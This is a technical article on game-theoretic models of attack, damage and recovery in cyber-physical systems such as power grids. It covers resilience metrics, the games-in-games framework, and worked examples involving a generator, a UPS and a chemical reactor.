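# Attacker-defender games that model attack, damage and recovery in cyber-physical systems

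## The system, the two players and the path from attack to recovery

Attacker-defender games for cyber-physical systems are mathematical models in which one player tries to disrupt computer-controlled machinery and the other tries to keep it working. A model of the physical process determines how much service is lost for each pair of choices the players make. Researchers use these games to decide where to spend on protection, how to run a damaged system, and how fast a given design would recover. The work draws on control engineering, operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation), game theory and computer security, and researchers in these fields disagree about how to build the models.

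### From an intrusion to a physical loss

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers and communication networks monitor and control. The computational and physical parts together determine how the system behaves, according to *cyber-physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An electricity distribution grid is a plain example. Its physical part consists of lines, transformers and circuit breakers, which are heavy switches that can interrupt a current. Sensors at the substations measure voltage and current, and a network carries the readings to a control room. Operators and software there decide what to change, and commands travel back to the breakers. Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the general pattern as a loop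 of sensors, controllers and actuators, the last being whatever acts on the process (here, the breakers). In its usual linear form the loop reads

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ
yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

where xₖ is the physical state at time step k, meaning the quantities that describe the process at that moment. The commands are uₖ, the sensor readings are yₖ, and wₖ and vₖ are random noise. The matrix A gives the way the state carries over from one step to the next, B the effect of commands on it, and C the part of it that the sensors pick up.

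An intruder in the network can change x only indirectly, by altering u or y. Altering u can open breakers that no operator wanted open, and altering y can make the controller correct an error that does not exist. The harm depends on the physical state at the time as well as on the intruder's access. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which blocking messages had little effect on a system that had already settled, while falsified messages could quickly push it into unsafe conditions.

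In a real attack on 23 December 2015, intruders remotely operated breakers at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine, within about half an hour of one another, and some 225,000 customers lost power. This account comes from *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The investigators interviewed staff at six organisations but could not examine the technical evidence themselves. The companies believed the intruders already had valid login credentials. At the end of the attack, the intruders wiped computers and disabled communication equipment at substations, and the investigators thought they did this to obstruct restoration. Two months later, power had been restored, but all three companies were still operating under constraints.

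A model that stopped at the blackout would therefore miss part of what the attackers were trying to do.

### The phases of a trajectory

A trajectory is the path of the system's performance over time, from before the attack to the end of recovery. For a grid under attack, it runs roughly as follows. During the intrusion, the attacker gains access and explores, possibly for months, while service stays at 100%. The physical effect begins when breakers open and customers lose supply, and overloads elsewhere may add to the loss. Performance then stays at its lowest level until someone works out what has happened and responds. Operators next reconnect some customers, sending crews to work the switches by hand if necessary. Repair is complete when the computers are clean and remote control works again.

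Full repair can come long after service returns, as it did in Ukraine. A graph of the share of customers connected would already have returned to 100% while the cyber state, the condition of the computers and networks, was still poor. A second attack during that time would have met a weaker defender than the first did.

Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications that draw resilience curves and found five milestones in common use: exposure to the hazard, first loss of performance, end of the cascading failures, start of recovery, and completion of recovery. Early curves, dating from 2003, had fewer milestones and were triangular, with an instant drop and a recovery that began at once. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts the triangle with the later trapezoid,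 which adds the spread of the disturbance and the period of degraded performance before recovery. For cyber-attacks, the time between exposure and first loss matters a great deal, because a defender who finds the intruder then loses no performance. Poulin and Kane warn against measuring only from the first loss, which leaves out the benefit of this early detection.

Modellers must also choose what the curve measures, such as the number of customers connected, energy delivered as a share of demand, or the quality of the supply. Poulin and Kane cite a study of a water network in which the number of customers served and the level in the tanks could diverge, so a recovery could look good on one measure and poor on the other.

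### Security, robustness and resilience

Engineers distinguish security, robustness and resilience as ways of keeping a system in service. Security means preventing an attack from succeeding. Robustness means withstanding disturbances that the designers expected, such as noise, faults or high demand on a hot afternoon. Resilience means recovering from events that got through, typically because nobody expected them or guarding against them cost too much. In *Dynamic games for secure and resilient control system design*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) treat security and robustness as properties that designers settle before the event, and resilience as something the system must deliver afterwards, while it is running.

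*Disentangling Resilience from Robustness* (Zhu and Başar, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with a two-mode model in which the system is either working or failed. In each period, a working system fails with probability p, and a failed system returns to work with probability r. Robustness, which here includes security, is whatever lowers p, and resilience is whatever raises r. If p = 0, a working system never fails and so needs no recovery plan, and if r = 1, no failure lasts more than one period.

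Over a long run, such a system works for a fraction r/(p + r) of the time. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.5, that is about 98.0%. Halving p or doubling r raises it to 99.0%, so the choice between them depends on which is cheaper. The severity of the disruption also matters, but a model with a single failed mode leaves it out. Zhu and Başar describe a network designer who can use the same budget to fortify links beforehand or repair them later. The designer does best to spend most of the money at the start if the expected disruption is mild, but to build a minimal network and save the rest for rebuilding if it is catastrophic.

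Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues count preparing for an attack and absorbing it as parts of resilience, along with recovery and adaptation. Zhu (2024), in *Foundations of Cyber Resilience*, also includes preparation. Defined this way, resilience includes much of what others call robustness, so "resilience" may refer to different things in different papers.

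### One number for the whole path

The most common summary of a trajectory is an area. The resilience index is the share of normal service that the system delivers over a stated period that includes the attack and the recovery:

R = (area under the actual performance curve) ÷ (area under the normal performance curve)

with both areas running over the same period. Poulin and Kane found area measures to be the most frequently adopted kind in their survey, and *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) still describes them as prevalent in research on energy systems.

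For example, suppose normal service is a constant 100% over an 8-hour period. An attack cuts service to 40% for 2 hours, operators restore it to 80% for the next 4 hours, and service is normal for the last 2 hours. The system delivers 0.8 + 3.2 + 2.0 = 6 full-service hours out of a possible 8, so R = 0.75. It loses 2 full-service hours, 1.2 while service is at 40% and 0.8 while it is at 80%.

A system that runs at a steady 75% for all 8 hours also loses 2 full-service hours and scores 0.75. In the first case, most customers had no service for two hours and then everybody recovered. In the second, a quarter of the service was missing the whole time, with no recovery by the end. The index is the same because it measures only the total service lost, not the shape of the path.

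Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025), who present *RESMETRIC*, a software tool for computing such measures, make the same point about deep, short dips and shallow, long ones. One remedy they offer is to count the time spent below a threshold, which helps only if somebody can justify the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the first system spends 2 hours below it and the second none. Raising the threshold to 78% reverses the ranking, with 2 hours for the first system and 8 for the second.

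The score also depends on the length of the period. Over 24 hours instead of 8, the system that recovered scores 22/24, or about 0.92, even though its recovery was no better. Poulin and Kane note that the index approaches 1 for any system that recovers fully as the period grows, so a score means little without its period. Normal service is also rarely constant in practice. Demand on a grid rises and falls through the day, so an outage at the evening peak leaves more energy undelivered than an equally long one at night.

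Averaging can also mislead when the model involves chance. Suppose a 2-hour total outage is equally likely to begin at the start of the day or four hours later. The average curve shows 50% service for a total of 4 hours. This gives the correct total loss of service, but the curve's lowest point is 50%, whereas service falls to zero in every actual run. Poulin and Kane found published studies that drew or measured such an "expected trajectory" as though it were a real one.

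Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, make a different criticism. Because an area is a cumulative total, it doesn't show separately how strongly the malicious software was acting and how strongly the defences were counteracting it, which an engineer needs to know to improve the defences. The index also mixes the three properties of the previous section. A grid that repels every attack scores 1, but one that fails and recovers within minutes scores nearly as high.

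### What a game adds to a failure model

Engineers usually model failure by giving each component a probability of breaking, then working out the expected loss or looking for combinations of failures that would bring the system down. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue that this is a poor guide to failures caused by an intelligent enemy. Under these methods, a system counts as sound if no single failure can stop it, or if the dangerous combinations are improbable enough. But an attacker can study the system and cause an improbable combination on purpose. Zhu and Başar describe the difference between the two kinds of threat with terms from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. They use "Augustinian devil" for chance and disorder, which follow rules and involve no intent to outwit anyone, and "Manichean devil" for an opponent who schemes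 and deceives.

A game models decisions whose results depend on one another. The players are the decision-makers, here an attacker and the operator who defends the grid. A strategy specifies what a player does in each situation they may face. A payoff is what a player gains or loses from a combination of strategies. The table below uses invented figures for a grid with two substations, north and south. The operator has one protection budget, and the attacker can attack one substation. Each entry is the number of full-service hours customers lose over an 8-hour period.

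| Operator's protection | Attack on north | Attack on south |
|---|---|---|
| All on north | 0.5 | 4 |
| All on south | 4 | 0.5 |
| Split between the two | 2 | 2 |

Suppose first that the only threat is flooding, which strikes the north substation in 80% of cases. If the operator protects north, customers lose 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 hours on average, against 2 hours if it splits the budget and 3.3 if it protects south, so it should spend the whole budget on north. But if the threat is an attacker who can see where the money went, the attacker strikes south, customers lose 4 hours and the resilience index falls to 0.5. An operator who expects this compares the worst loss in each row (4, 4 and 2 hours) and splits the budget, for a loss of 2 hours and an index of 0.75.

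The table describes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This suits an attacker whose only aim is to disrupt service. It fits less well if each attempt uses up the attacker's resources, or if the attacker wants money or publicity, because the attacker's gain then no longer equals the defender's loss.

The result can depend on who moves first and who sees the move. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. If the operator moves first, the loss is 2 hours, as above. If the attacker moves first, the operator sees which substation is under attack and protects it, and the loss is half an hour.

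If both players must choose without seeing the other's choice, an operator facing an attacker who always attacked north would soon always protect north. The attacker does better to pick a substation by tossing a coin. Against the coin toss, the operator loses 2.25 hours on average by protecting either substation alone and 2 hours by splitting the budget, so the operator splits. Against a split budget, the attacker causes a loss of 2 hours whichever substation it attacks. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a saddle point of the zero-sum game. Game theorists call the coin toss a mixed strategy and the 2 hours the value of the game.

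Brown and colleagues use Stackelberg games in which the attacker moves first, has a perfect model of how the operator will then run the system, and exploits that model fully. They concede that these assumptions are strong but defend them as prudent, because a less capable attacker can do no more damage than the plan allows for. A defender who plans this way may spend some money on stopping attacks that nobody could carry out.

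What each player knows can matter as much as the payoffs. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence against it. The defender can cut that number to 100,000 by defending against only one plan, or to 200,000 by defending against both. On the stated odds, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should apparently concentrate on B.

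But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it; otherwise the attacker uses A. Concentrating on B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender estimated the chances of success correctly but wrongly treated the attacker's choice as fixed, when it depended on something the attacker would learn later.

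In the same example, if the attacker can investigate both plans thoroughly, the chance of any attack drops to 72%, because in the remaining cases the attacker learns that neither plan would succeed and does not attack. Attackers, unlike floods, can also respond to risk assessments. Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong.

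### Four ways to build the model

Combining a game and a physical process in one model is difficult in practice because the process changes continuously under physical laws, the computers switch abruptly between conditions such as normal and compromised, and both players may act at any time. Researchers have dealt with this in four ways.

- Huang and colleagues, like Zhu and Başar, keep everything and solve the physical process and the cyber conflict together, as a hybrid game.
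- Brown and colleagues cut the story down to three decisions, which are protection, attack and the operator's response, and compute the best choice at each.
- Modellers who work with stochastic games treat a continuing conflict as a series of moves between a limited number of states, with probabilities that depend on what both players do.
- Kott and colleagues start from experiments, recording how performance falls and recovers under attack, and then fit the simplest equations that reproduce the curves.

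These approaches differ in modelling burden, which is the structure, data and computation a model needs to give an answer. Their users disagree about what the extra burden adds. They dispute how much physical detail it takes to change a decision, since a coarse model of power flows may identify the same critical breakers as a detailed one. They also disagree about the cyber side, where a game needs figures for how often intrusions succeed and how long they go unnoticed, but few operators have them. Another question is whether real attackers and defenders choose as the games assume, with clear aims and good knowledge of each other. A model's trajectory also has to resemble what happened in places like Ukraine, where the attack targeted the means of recovery as well as the power supply.

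## Solving the physical process and the cyber conflict as one game

The most complete way to connect an attack to its physical effects is to solve the equations of the machinery together with the contest over its computers. Zhu and Başar (2011), in *Robust and Resilient Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a model and applied it to a generator in a power grid. They argue that designers cannot settle either half alone. An administrator deciding how to defend the computers needs to know how much damage a successful attack would do, which depends on how well the generator's controller copes afterwards. The engineer designing the controller needs to know how often attacks will succeed, which depends on the defence. The joint model calculates both quantities, which designers working on each half separately would have to guess.

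The model is a hybrid game that combines a physical state that changes continuously with a cyber state that jumps between a few values. A controller counters physical disturbances on a timescale of seconds, while a defender counters an attacker on a timescale of days.

### Physical motion and cyber jumps

The physical part of the model is a differential equation:

dx/dt = f(t, x, u, w; θ)

Here x is the physical state, such as a generator's speed and power output, and dx/dt is its rate of change at time t. The controller chooses u, for instance the signal that sets the current in the generator's magnets. The disturbance w, such as a fluctuating load, pushes the process off course but stays within a known range. The cyber state is θ, say 1 for normal and 2 for compromised. The function f describes the physics and is different for each value of θ. When an intruder disables a breaker, x continues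 from its current value but follows different equations.

The cyber state changes at random. If it is i now, the probability that it will be j after a short time Δ is about λᵢⱼΔ, where λᵢⱼ is the transition rate from i to j. A rate of 0.1 per day means a wait of ten days on average. The defender chooses from a list of defences and the attacker from a list of attacks, and the modeller must supply a rate for each combination. Either player may randomise. If the defender uses the mixed strategy F and the attacker uses G, λᵢⱼ(F, G) is the average of these rates, weighted by the probability of each combination. For example, if attacks succeed at a rate of 0.1 against a defended system and 0.95 against an undefended one, a defender who defends half the time faces a rate of 0.525.

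Zhu and Başar simplify the problem with time-scale separation, the assumption that the physical process settles before the cyber state changes again. They put cyber events on a scale of days and physical motion on a scale of seconds, arguing that attackers strike control systems less often than ordinary computer networks and that components fail slowly compared with the motion of the plant. The defender can then assign one physical cost to each cyber state and plan the defence without tracking every swing of the generator. The assumption fails if an attacker strikes again while the generator is still swinging.

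### The controller's game against disturbances

Within each cyber state, the controller tries to keep a running cost low while the disturbance pushes it up. This is a differential game, a game in continuous time whose state follows differential equations that the players influence. Nobody need actually be choosing the disturbance. Engineers design against the worst one because a controller that copes with it will cope with the others. The cost is

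J = E ∫ [c(x, u; θ) − γ²|w|²] dt

where c penalises both deviations from the target and control effort, and E averages over the random jumps of θ. The term −γ²|w|² charges the disturbance for its size, since an unlimited disturbance would always win. The smallest γ at which the controller can keep the cost finite is a measure of robustness: the smaller it is, the less harm a disturbance of given energy can do. Engineers call this kind of design H∞ ("H-infinity") control.

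Let Vⁱ(t, x) be the cost still to come when the cyber state is i, the physical state is x and both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, which takes its name from Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the theory of differential games:

−∂Vⁱ/∂t = minᵤ max_w { (∂Vⁱ/∂x)·f(t, x, u, w; i) + c(x, u; i) − γ²|w|² + Σⱼ λᵢⱼVʲ }

The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost falls as time passes. On the right, the term containing f is the change in that cost as x moves, and c − γ²|w|² is the cost accruing now. The last sum covers the cyber jumps. Since λᵢᵢ equals minus the total rate of leaving state i, the sum equals Σ λᵢⱼ(Vʲ − Vⁱ), which weights the extra cost of each possible jump by its rate. Each cyber state has its own equation, and solving the one for the normal state requires knowing the cost of the compromised state.

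An invented plant with a single variable shows what this does to the controller. Suppose that the plant obeys dx/dt = u when normal and dx/dt = x + u when compromised, so that after an attack it drifts away from its target unless the controller holds it. The running cost is x² + u², and there is no disturbance. For systems of this kind Vⁱ = zᵢx², and the best control is u = −zᵢx. If the compromised state is permanent, z₂ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. With no risk of attack, z₁ = 1. With a transition rate of 0.5, z₁ solves

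1 − z₁² + 0.5(2.41 − z₁) = 0

and comes to 1.26. The controller should therefore act about a quarter more strongly on a perfectly healthy plant, because any deviation that remains when an attack succeeds will be expensive to correct. If a better defence cuts the rate to 0.05, z₁ drops to 1.03 and the controller can almost ignore the threat.

For linear systems with many variables, Zhu and Başar obtain the same pattern in matrices, with u = −Rᵢ⁻¹Bᵢ′Zᵢx and

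Aᵢ′Zᵢ + ZᵢAᵢ − Zᵢ(BᵢRᵢ⁻¹Bᵢ′ − γ⁻²DᵢDᵢ′)Zᵢ + Qᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼZⱼ = 0

The matrix Aᵢ describes how the plant moves by itself in cyber state i, Bᵢ the effect of the control and Dᵢ the effect of the disturbance. Qᵢ and Rᵢ are the weights on deviations and on control effort, and a prime marks a transposed matrix. Equations of this form are called Riccati equations, and standard software solves them well. The control law changes whenever θ does, and Zhu and Başar assume that the controller always has the exact values of x and θ.

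### The defender's game against the attacker

The costs Vⁱ become the stakes in the contest over the computers. This is a stochastic game, and its values v(i) satisfy

βv(i) = val { Vⁱ(F, G) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(F, G)v(j) }

where "val" is the value of the zero-sum game in the braces, in the same sense as the value of the two-substation table in the previous section. The discount rate β gives a cost k days ahead a weight of e^(−βk), so later losses count for less. If the rates vary continuously with the strategies and the costs are bounded, the game has a saddle point in strategies that depend only on the current cyber state and not on the history. A computer can look for it by value iteration, which starts from a guess at v, solves the small game in each cyber state, puts the answers back in as the new guess, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

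Each game depends on the other's solution, because the strategies F and G set the rates in the Isaacs equation and so change Vⁱ, while Vⁱ sets the stakes on which F and G depend. Zhu and Başar define a robust and resilient design as a set of strategies for the controller, disturbance, defender and attacker that satisfies the conditions of both games at once. Robustness comes from the controller's game within each cyber state, and resilience comes from keeping the cost down after a jump.

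### The generator example

Their test system is a single generator connected to a network so large that the generator cannot affect its voltage. The physical state has three parts: the power angle δ (how far the rotor runs ahead of the network), the speed ω relative to the network, and the electrical power P that the generator delivers. With their figures, the equations for δ and ω are

dδ/dt = ω
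dω/dt = −0.625ω + 39.3(0.9 − P)

where 0.9 is the mechanical power from the turbine, on a standardised scale. If P suddenly drops to 0.8, the rotor begins to accelerate at 3.9 radians per second every second. A third equation describes how the controller can change P by adjusting the magnets, and the disturbance enters there.

The cyber state is either normal (1) or post-attack (2), for instance after an intruder has damaged circuit breakers. The defender chooses whether to defend, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. The failure rate p is 0.1 if the attacker attacks a defended system, 0.95 if the attacker attacks an undefended one, and 0.05 if there is no attack, since equipment sometimes fails by itself.

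Zhu and Başar calculate a post-attack cost of V² = 7.2075×10⁴, a weighted total with no physical unit. They set β = 1 and allow no exit from the post-attack state, so v(2) = V². In the normal state, a given pair of choices leads to

v(1) = V¹ + p·v(2) − p·v(1)

With H = V¹ + p·v(2), this gives v(1) = H/(1 + p). The table shows the published value of H and the resulting H/(1 + p) for each pair of choices.

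| Defender | Attacker | Failure rate p | H (×10⁴) | H/(1 + p) (×10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends | Attacks | 0.10 | 1.4396 | 1.3087 |
| Defends | Abstains | 0.05 | 0.9994 | 0.9518 |
| Does not defend | Attacks | 0.95 | 8.4867 | 4.3522 |
| Does not defend | Abstains | 0.05 | 0.9994 | 0.9518 |

The defender wants these costs low and the attacker wants them high. Attacking raises the cost whatever the defender does, and defending is the best reply to an attack, so the saddle point is "defend, attack". Its value is 1.4396×10⁴/1.1 = 1.3087×10⁴, the same value that Zhu and Başar publish. However, they also write that the attacker should not attack, which is inconsistent with the published value because not attacking would give 0.9994×10⁴/1.05, or about 0.952×10⁴.

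The cause is probably a mismatch in sign. In their general theory, the defender maximises a measure of performance and the attacker minimises it, but V is a cost. An attacker minimising this cost would indeed choose not to attack.

The example assigns no cost to attacking or defending, so the choices are obvious. The gap is more informative, since the cost for a generator under attack is more than three times as high without defense as with it. Subtracting p·v(2) from H gives V¹, the controller's own cost in the normal state. It is 0.64×10⁴ at a failure rate of 0.05, 0.72×10⁴ at 0.1 and 1.64×10⁴ at 0.95, so the cyber conflict does change the physical problem. The change looks too large, though, because a failure rate measured per day should hardly matter to a controller that settles the generator in seconds. Zhu and Başar seem to have used the same figures for both time scales.

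Zhu and Başar's example covers only part of recovery. In their simulation, a failure occurs at time 10 and the controller brings the generator's speed back under control, but the cyber state stays compromised permanently because the rate from state 2 back to state 1 is zero. They explain that operators cannot restore the system immediately, but a zero rate means that operators can never restore it. The zero rate also violates a condition of their theorem for linear systems, which requires that the system can eventually reach every cyber state from every other.

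Adding repair is simple on paper. Suppose that operators restore the computers at a rate of 0.5, the attacker keeps attacking a defended system, and V¹ and V² stay as they were. (In a full solution they would fall too.) Then

v(2) = (V² + 0.5·v(1))/1.5
v(1) = (V¹ + 0.1·v(2))/1.1

which give v(2) ≈ 5.18×10⁴ and v(1) ≈ 1.12×10⁴. The prospect of repair lowers the cost of being compromised by 28%, and the cost of being healthy but exposed by 14%.

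### A compromised state that can end

In *Resilient Control of Cyber-Physical Systems against Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2013) modelled a system that can return to normal after being compromised. Their plant is an uninterruptible power supply, which can keep life-support equipment running when the mains fail. The attacker clogs its communication channels, delaying sensor readings and commands. The defender has two libraries of detection rules, each suited to one of two attacks, but can load only one at a time. If the loaded library matches the attack, the system is in the normal state at the next stage. Otherwise, it is in the compromised state.

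In the normal state, a message has a 1% chance of being late if the library is right and a 3% or 5% chance if it is wrong. In the compromised state, the chance ranges from 6% to 10%. For every combination, Yuan and colleagues compute the worst-case performance of the best available controller and use it as the payoff in the cyber game. This value, where higher is worse, ranges from 0.099 to 0.164 in the normal state and from 0.196 to 0.808 in the compromised state.

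Both players have to randomize here, because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. At the saddle point, the defender loads the first library with probability 0.43 in the normal state and 0.23 in the compromised state. The corresponding game values are 0.337 and 0.530. In this case, both the values and the strategies can be derived from the published tables.

The strategies also determine how long a compromise lasts. In the normal state, the defender picks the wrong library with probability 0.51. In the compromised state, the defender picks the right one with probability 0.36, so a compromise lasts 2.8 stages on average and the system spends about 59% of its time compromised. That share, which would be alarming for life-support equipment, reflects an invented table in which every wrong guess lets the attacker in.

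In simulations, the jointly designed controller performed much better than an H∞ controller designed without regard to the computers. But the system also entered the compromised state more often in the H∞ run, so the difference in performance was not due to the controller alone.

### Games inside games

Zhu and Başar named the general pattern the "games-in-games principle" in a 2015 article, *Game-theoretic methods for robustness, security, and resilience of cyberphysical control systems*. The controller's game against disturbances is nested inside the defender's game against the attacker. The inner game uses transition rates from the outer game, which in turn uses costs from the inner game. A summary of a related research project, *A Meta-Game Theoretic Approach to Cyber-Physical Co Design*, describes the project's aims as "impact-aware" defence of the computers and "cyber-aware" control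 of the plant.

The principle lets a modeller replace one game and keep the rest, provided the new game exchanges the same quantities with its neighbours. *iSTRICT* (2018) uses three linked layers to model autonomous vehicles that rely on measurements from remote sources. In the cyber layer, attackers and defenders compete for control of cloud services. In the communication layer, a vehicle decides whether to trust what the cloud sends. This is a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other must infer from a message. In the physical layer, optimal control determines how much a good or bad message affects the vehicle, and this sets the payoffs in the layers above.

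The method repeatedly computes each layer's best response to the others until none of them changes. The result is called a "Gestalt Nash equilibrium", and *iSTRICT* proves that one exists under certain assumptions. In the vehicle example, letting vehicles choose whom to trust puts an upper limit on the probability that the cloud is compromised, regardless of the costs of attack and defence.

*Control Challenges* (Zhu, 2020) extends the idea from layers to stages, so that planning, operation and recovery decisions are designed together. This covers more of the path from intrusion to repair, but each added stage adds its own states and rates.

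### Acting at every step of the plant

In *A Moving-Horizon Hybrid Stochastic Game for Secure Control of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2017) make each stage of the game one time step of the plant instead of separating the time scales, so the defender can react to the plant's current behavior. The game's state combines the recent history of x with one of three detector modes. In the "safe" mode the detector has caught an attack, in "no detection" it has raised no alarm, and in "false alarm" it has raised one without cause.

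The plant follows the linear loop of the previous section. The attacker can falsify the sensor readings y by adding false data or by replaying old readings that make the plant look calm when it no longer is. At each stage, the defender chooses a combination of controller, detector and estimator (the program that infers x from the readings), because there isn't enough computing power to run all the options at once. The chosen detector's success rate determines the probabilities of the next mode, and a false alarm carries a fixed penalty because operators must stop the plant to investigate.

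This closer coupling makes the game much harder to solve. Value iteration over a fixed number of stages works backwards from the last one. Here the stakes at the last stage depend on the physical state, which depends on every earlier move, and a backward calculation has not yet reached those moves. Miao and colleagues offer two ways round the difficulty. A bounding algorithm allows for the extreme physical states that earlier moves could produce, and gives an upper limit on the defender's cost. A moving-horizon algorithm looks one stage ahead, solves the small game in front of it, makes the move and starts again from wherever the plant has gone. Their computing times show the difference:

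| Stages in the game | Moving-horizon algorithm | Bounding algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 50 | 5.0 seconds | 58.6 seconds |
| 100 | 8.4 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 500 | 41 seconds | 20 hours |

In theory the gap should be even wider. If the attacker has M actions and the defender has N, the bounding algorithm has to solve on the order of (MN)ᴷ small games over K stages, compared with KMN for the moving-horizon method. With two actions each and 500 stages, the bounding algorithm would have to solve about 4⁵⁰⁰ games. No computer could do that in 20 hours, so the program evidently did less work than the formula implies.

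The test plant is an unstable chemical batch reactor with four state variables, and the attacker replays old readings from it. The defender switches between the controller with the lowest control cost and one that adds small random changes to its commands. These changes make a replay easier to detect, because old readings show no response to them, but they also disturb the reactor. Over 50 stages, both algorithms had lower control costs than using the second controller all the time, and they detected the attack almost as often. The bounding algorithm had a lower cost than the moving-horizon algorithm.

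Miao and colleagues had calculated the strategies for replay delays of 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and the advantage persisted when they tried a 25-second delay. They caution that the method guarantees nothing against kinds of attack not on the list.

The model's "safe" mode is permanent, and the defender wins when the system reaches it. The model therefore covers an attack from intrusion to detection, but not the cleaning and restarting that follow.

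### When looking has a price

In the games described so far, the defender receives readings without having to pay for them. Huang, Xiong and Zhu (2020), in *Cross-Layer Coordinated Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, made observation itself part of the contest. Their attacker can push on the plant and jam its sensors at the same time:

xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + Bᵈuₙᵈ + Bᵃuₙᵃ + Cwₙ

Here uᵈ is the defender's control, uᵃ is the attacker's, and w is random noise. The matrices Bᵈ and Bᵃ describe how strongly each player can move the plant. At each stage the defender decides whether to request a reading and the attacker decides whether to jam it, each at a cost. A reading arrives only if the defender requests it and the attacker does not jam it, and both players then see it.

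Because the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, each player's best control is a fixed matrix times the current estimate of x, and a computer can calculate those matrices in advance without knowing who will look or jam. The decisions to look and jam then depend on the cost of looking, the cost of jamming and the value of a reading, meaning the future cost that it would save the defender. Suppose that looking costs nothing, jamming costs 15 and the defender announces first whether to look. The attacker will jam a reading with a value of 20 but not one with a value of 12. If the two must choose simultaneously and the reading's value exceeds both the cost of looking and the cost of jamming, no pair of fixed choices is stable. A defender who expects no jamming will look, an attacker who expects the defender to look will jam, and a defender who expects jamming will avoid the cost of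 looking.

Huang, Xiong and Zhu tested the model on a plant with one variable, xₙ₊₁ = axₙ + uₙᵈ + uₙᵃ + wₙ, over 30 stages, with free observation and a jamming cost of 15. The results depended heavily on a, which determines whether a deviation shrinks or grows when nobody intervenes.

- At a = 0.5, deviations die out quickly. Losing a reading does little harm, and the attacker never jams.
- At a = 0.9, the attacker saves its jamming for the last stages, because the final deviation counts eight times as heavily as earlier ones.
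- At a = 1.1, deviations grow, and the attacker jams every reading so that the defender cannot stabilise the plant.

Both players' choices also depended on the attacker's physical power. With a = 0.9 and a low penalty for pushing on the plant, the defender sometimes declined a reading that carried no penalty, because the attacker would have used it to aim its push better. When the penalty for pushing was high, the defender took a reading at every stage and the attacker jammed more often. Analyzing the computers separately would miss this interaction, so the example is good evidence for the coupled approach.

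Another result stems more from how the game assigns payoffs. At a = 1.1, the defender keeps requesting readings that the attacker is sure to jam. This happens because the game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker loses by jamming counts as a gain for the defender, although a real operator would gain nothing from that loss.

Even for this small game, the exact method needs up to 2ᴺ⁺¹ stored values for N stages when readings are noisy, or about two billion for N = 30. Huang, Xiong and Zhu instead used an iterative method for their results, which is not guaranteed to converge. The model also has no lasting cyber state. Jamming affects one stage at a time, so the defender has nothing to repair.

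### Recent hybrid and differential games

Pan and Zhu (2025), in *A Games-in-Games Paradigm for Strategic Hybrid Jump-Diffusions*, give the 2011 scheme a more rigorous mathematical basis and add continuous random noise and sudden jumps in the physical state. The outer players now commit to their strategies first and the inner players respond, as in a Stackelberg game. In the linear version, each transition rate is a baseline plus a term that depends on both outer players' mixed strategies. The outer cost also includes a penalty for concentrating on one action, which ensures that the outer game has a single solution at each moment.

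Zhu and Başar assumed in 2011 that the cost function V existed and was smooth. For the linear case over a finite period, Pan and Zhu prove that the coupled Riccati equations have a unique solution throughout the period if the control is at least as powerful as the disturbance in every cyber state. This condition is hard for a damaged plant to meet, since it may have lost some of its actuators. Outside a few well-behaved classes of games, a modeller must also check case by case that the order of minimising and maximising makes no difference. If it does, the game may have no saddle point. Pan and Zhu tried the method on a trader who quotes prices in a hostile financial market, so the new theory has yet to be tested on a physical system.

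Most of the solved examples rely on linear equations, although real plants are often nonlinear. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) treats nonlinear plants as a differential game in which the attacker's signal enters through the same channel as the random noise:

dx = f(x)dt + g(x)u dt + h(x)(a dt + dW)

In this equation u is the defender's control, a is the attacker's signal and dW is the noise, while g and h describe how these inputs affect the plant. The game penalizes the attacker in proportion to the square of a, so a large push is penalized much more than a small one that could pass for noise. Path-integral methods can solve games with this structure by averaging over many simulated random paths, without a grid covering every possible physical state. The model is more physically realistic, but its cyber side is simpler, with no θ that jumps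 and no repair.

Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Detection-Control Games under Hidden Modes*, question the assumption that the controller can see the cyber state. Their plant has a normal and a compromised mode, and a detector has to infer the mode from noisy readings. The players are the detector, which wants an accurate belief, and the controller, which wants a steady plant. Both are on the defender's side, and no attacker chooses anything. The detector holds a probability π that the mode is normal and updates it after each reading by the rule

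log[π/(1 − π)] (new) = log[π/(1 − π)] (old) + β·log(L₀/L₁)

where L₀ and L₁ are the likelihoods of the reading in the normal and the compromised mode. Here β is the detector's sensitivity, and β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian rule.
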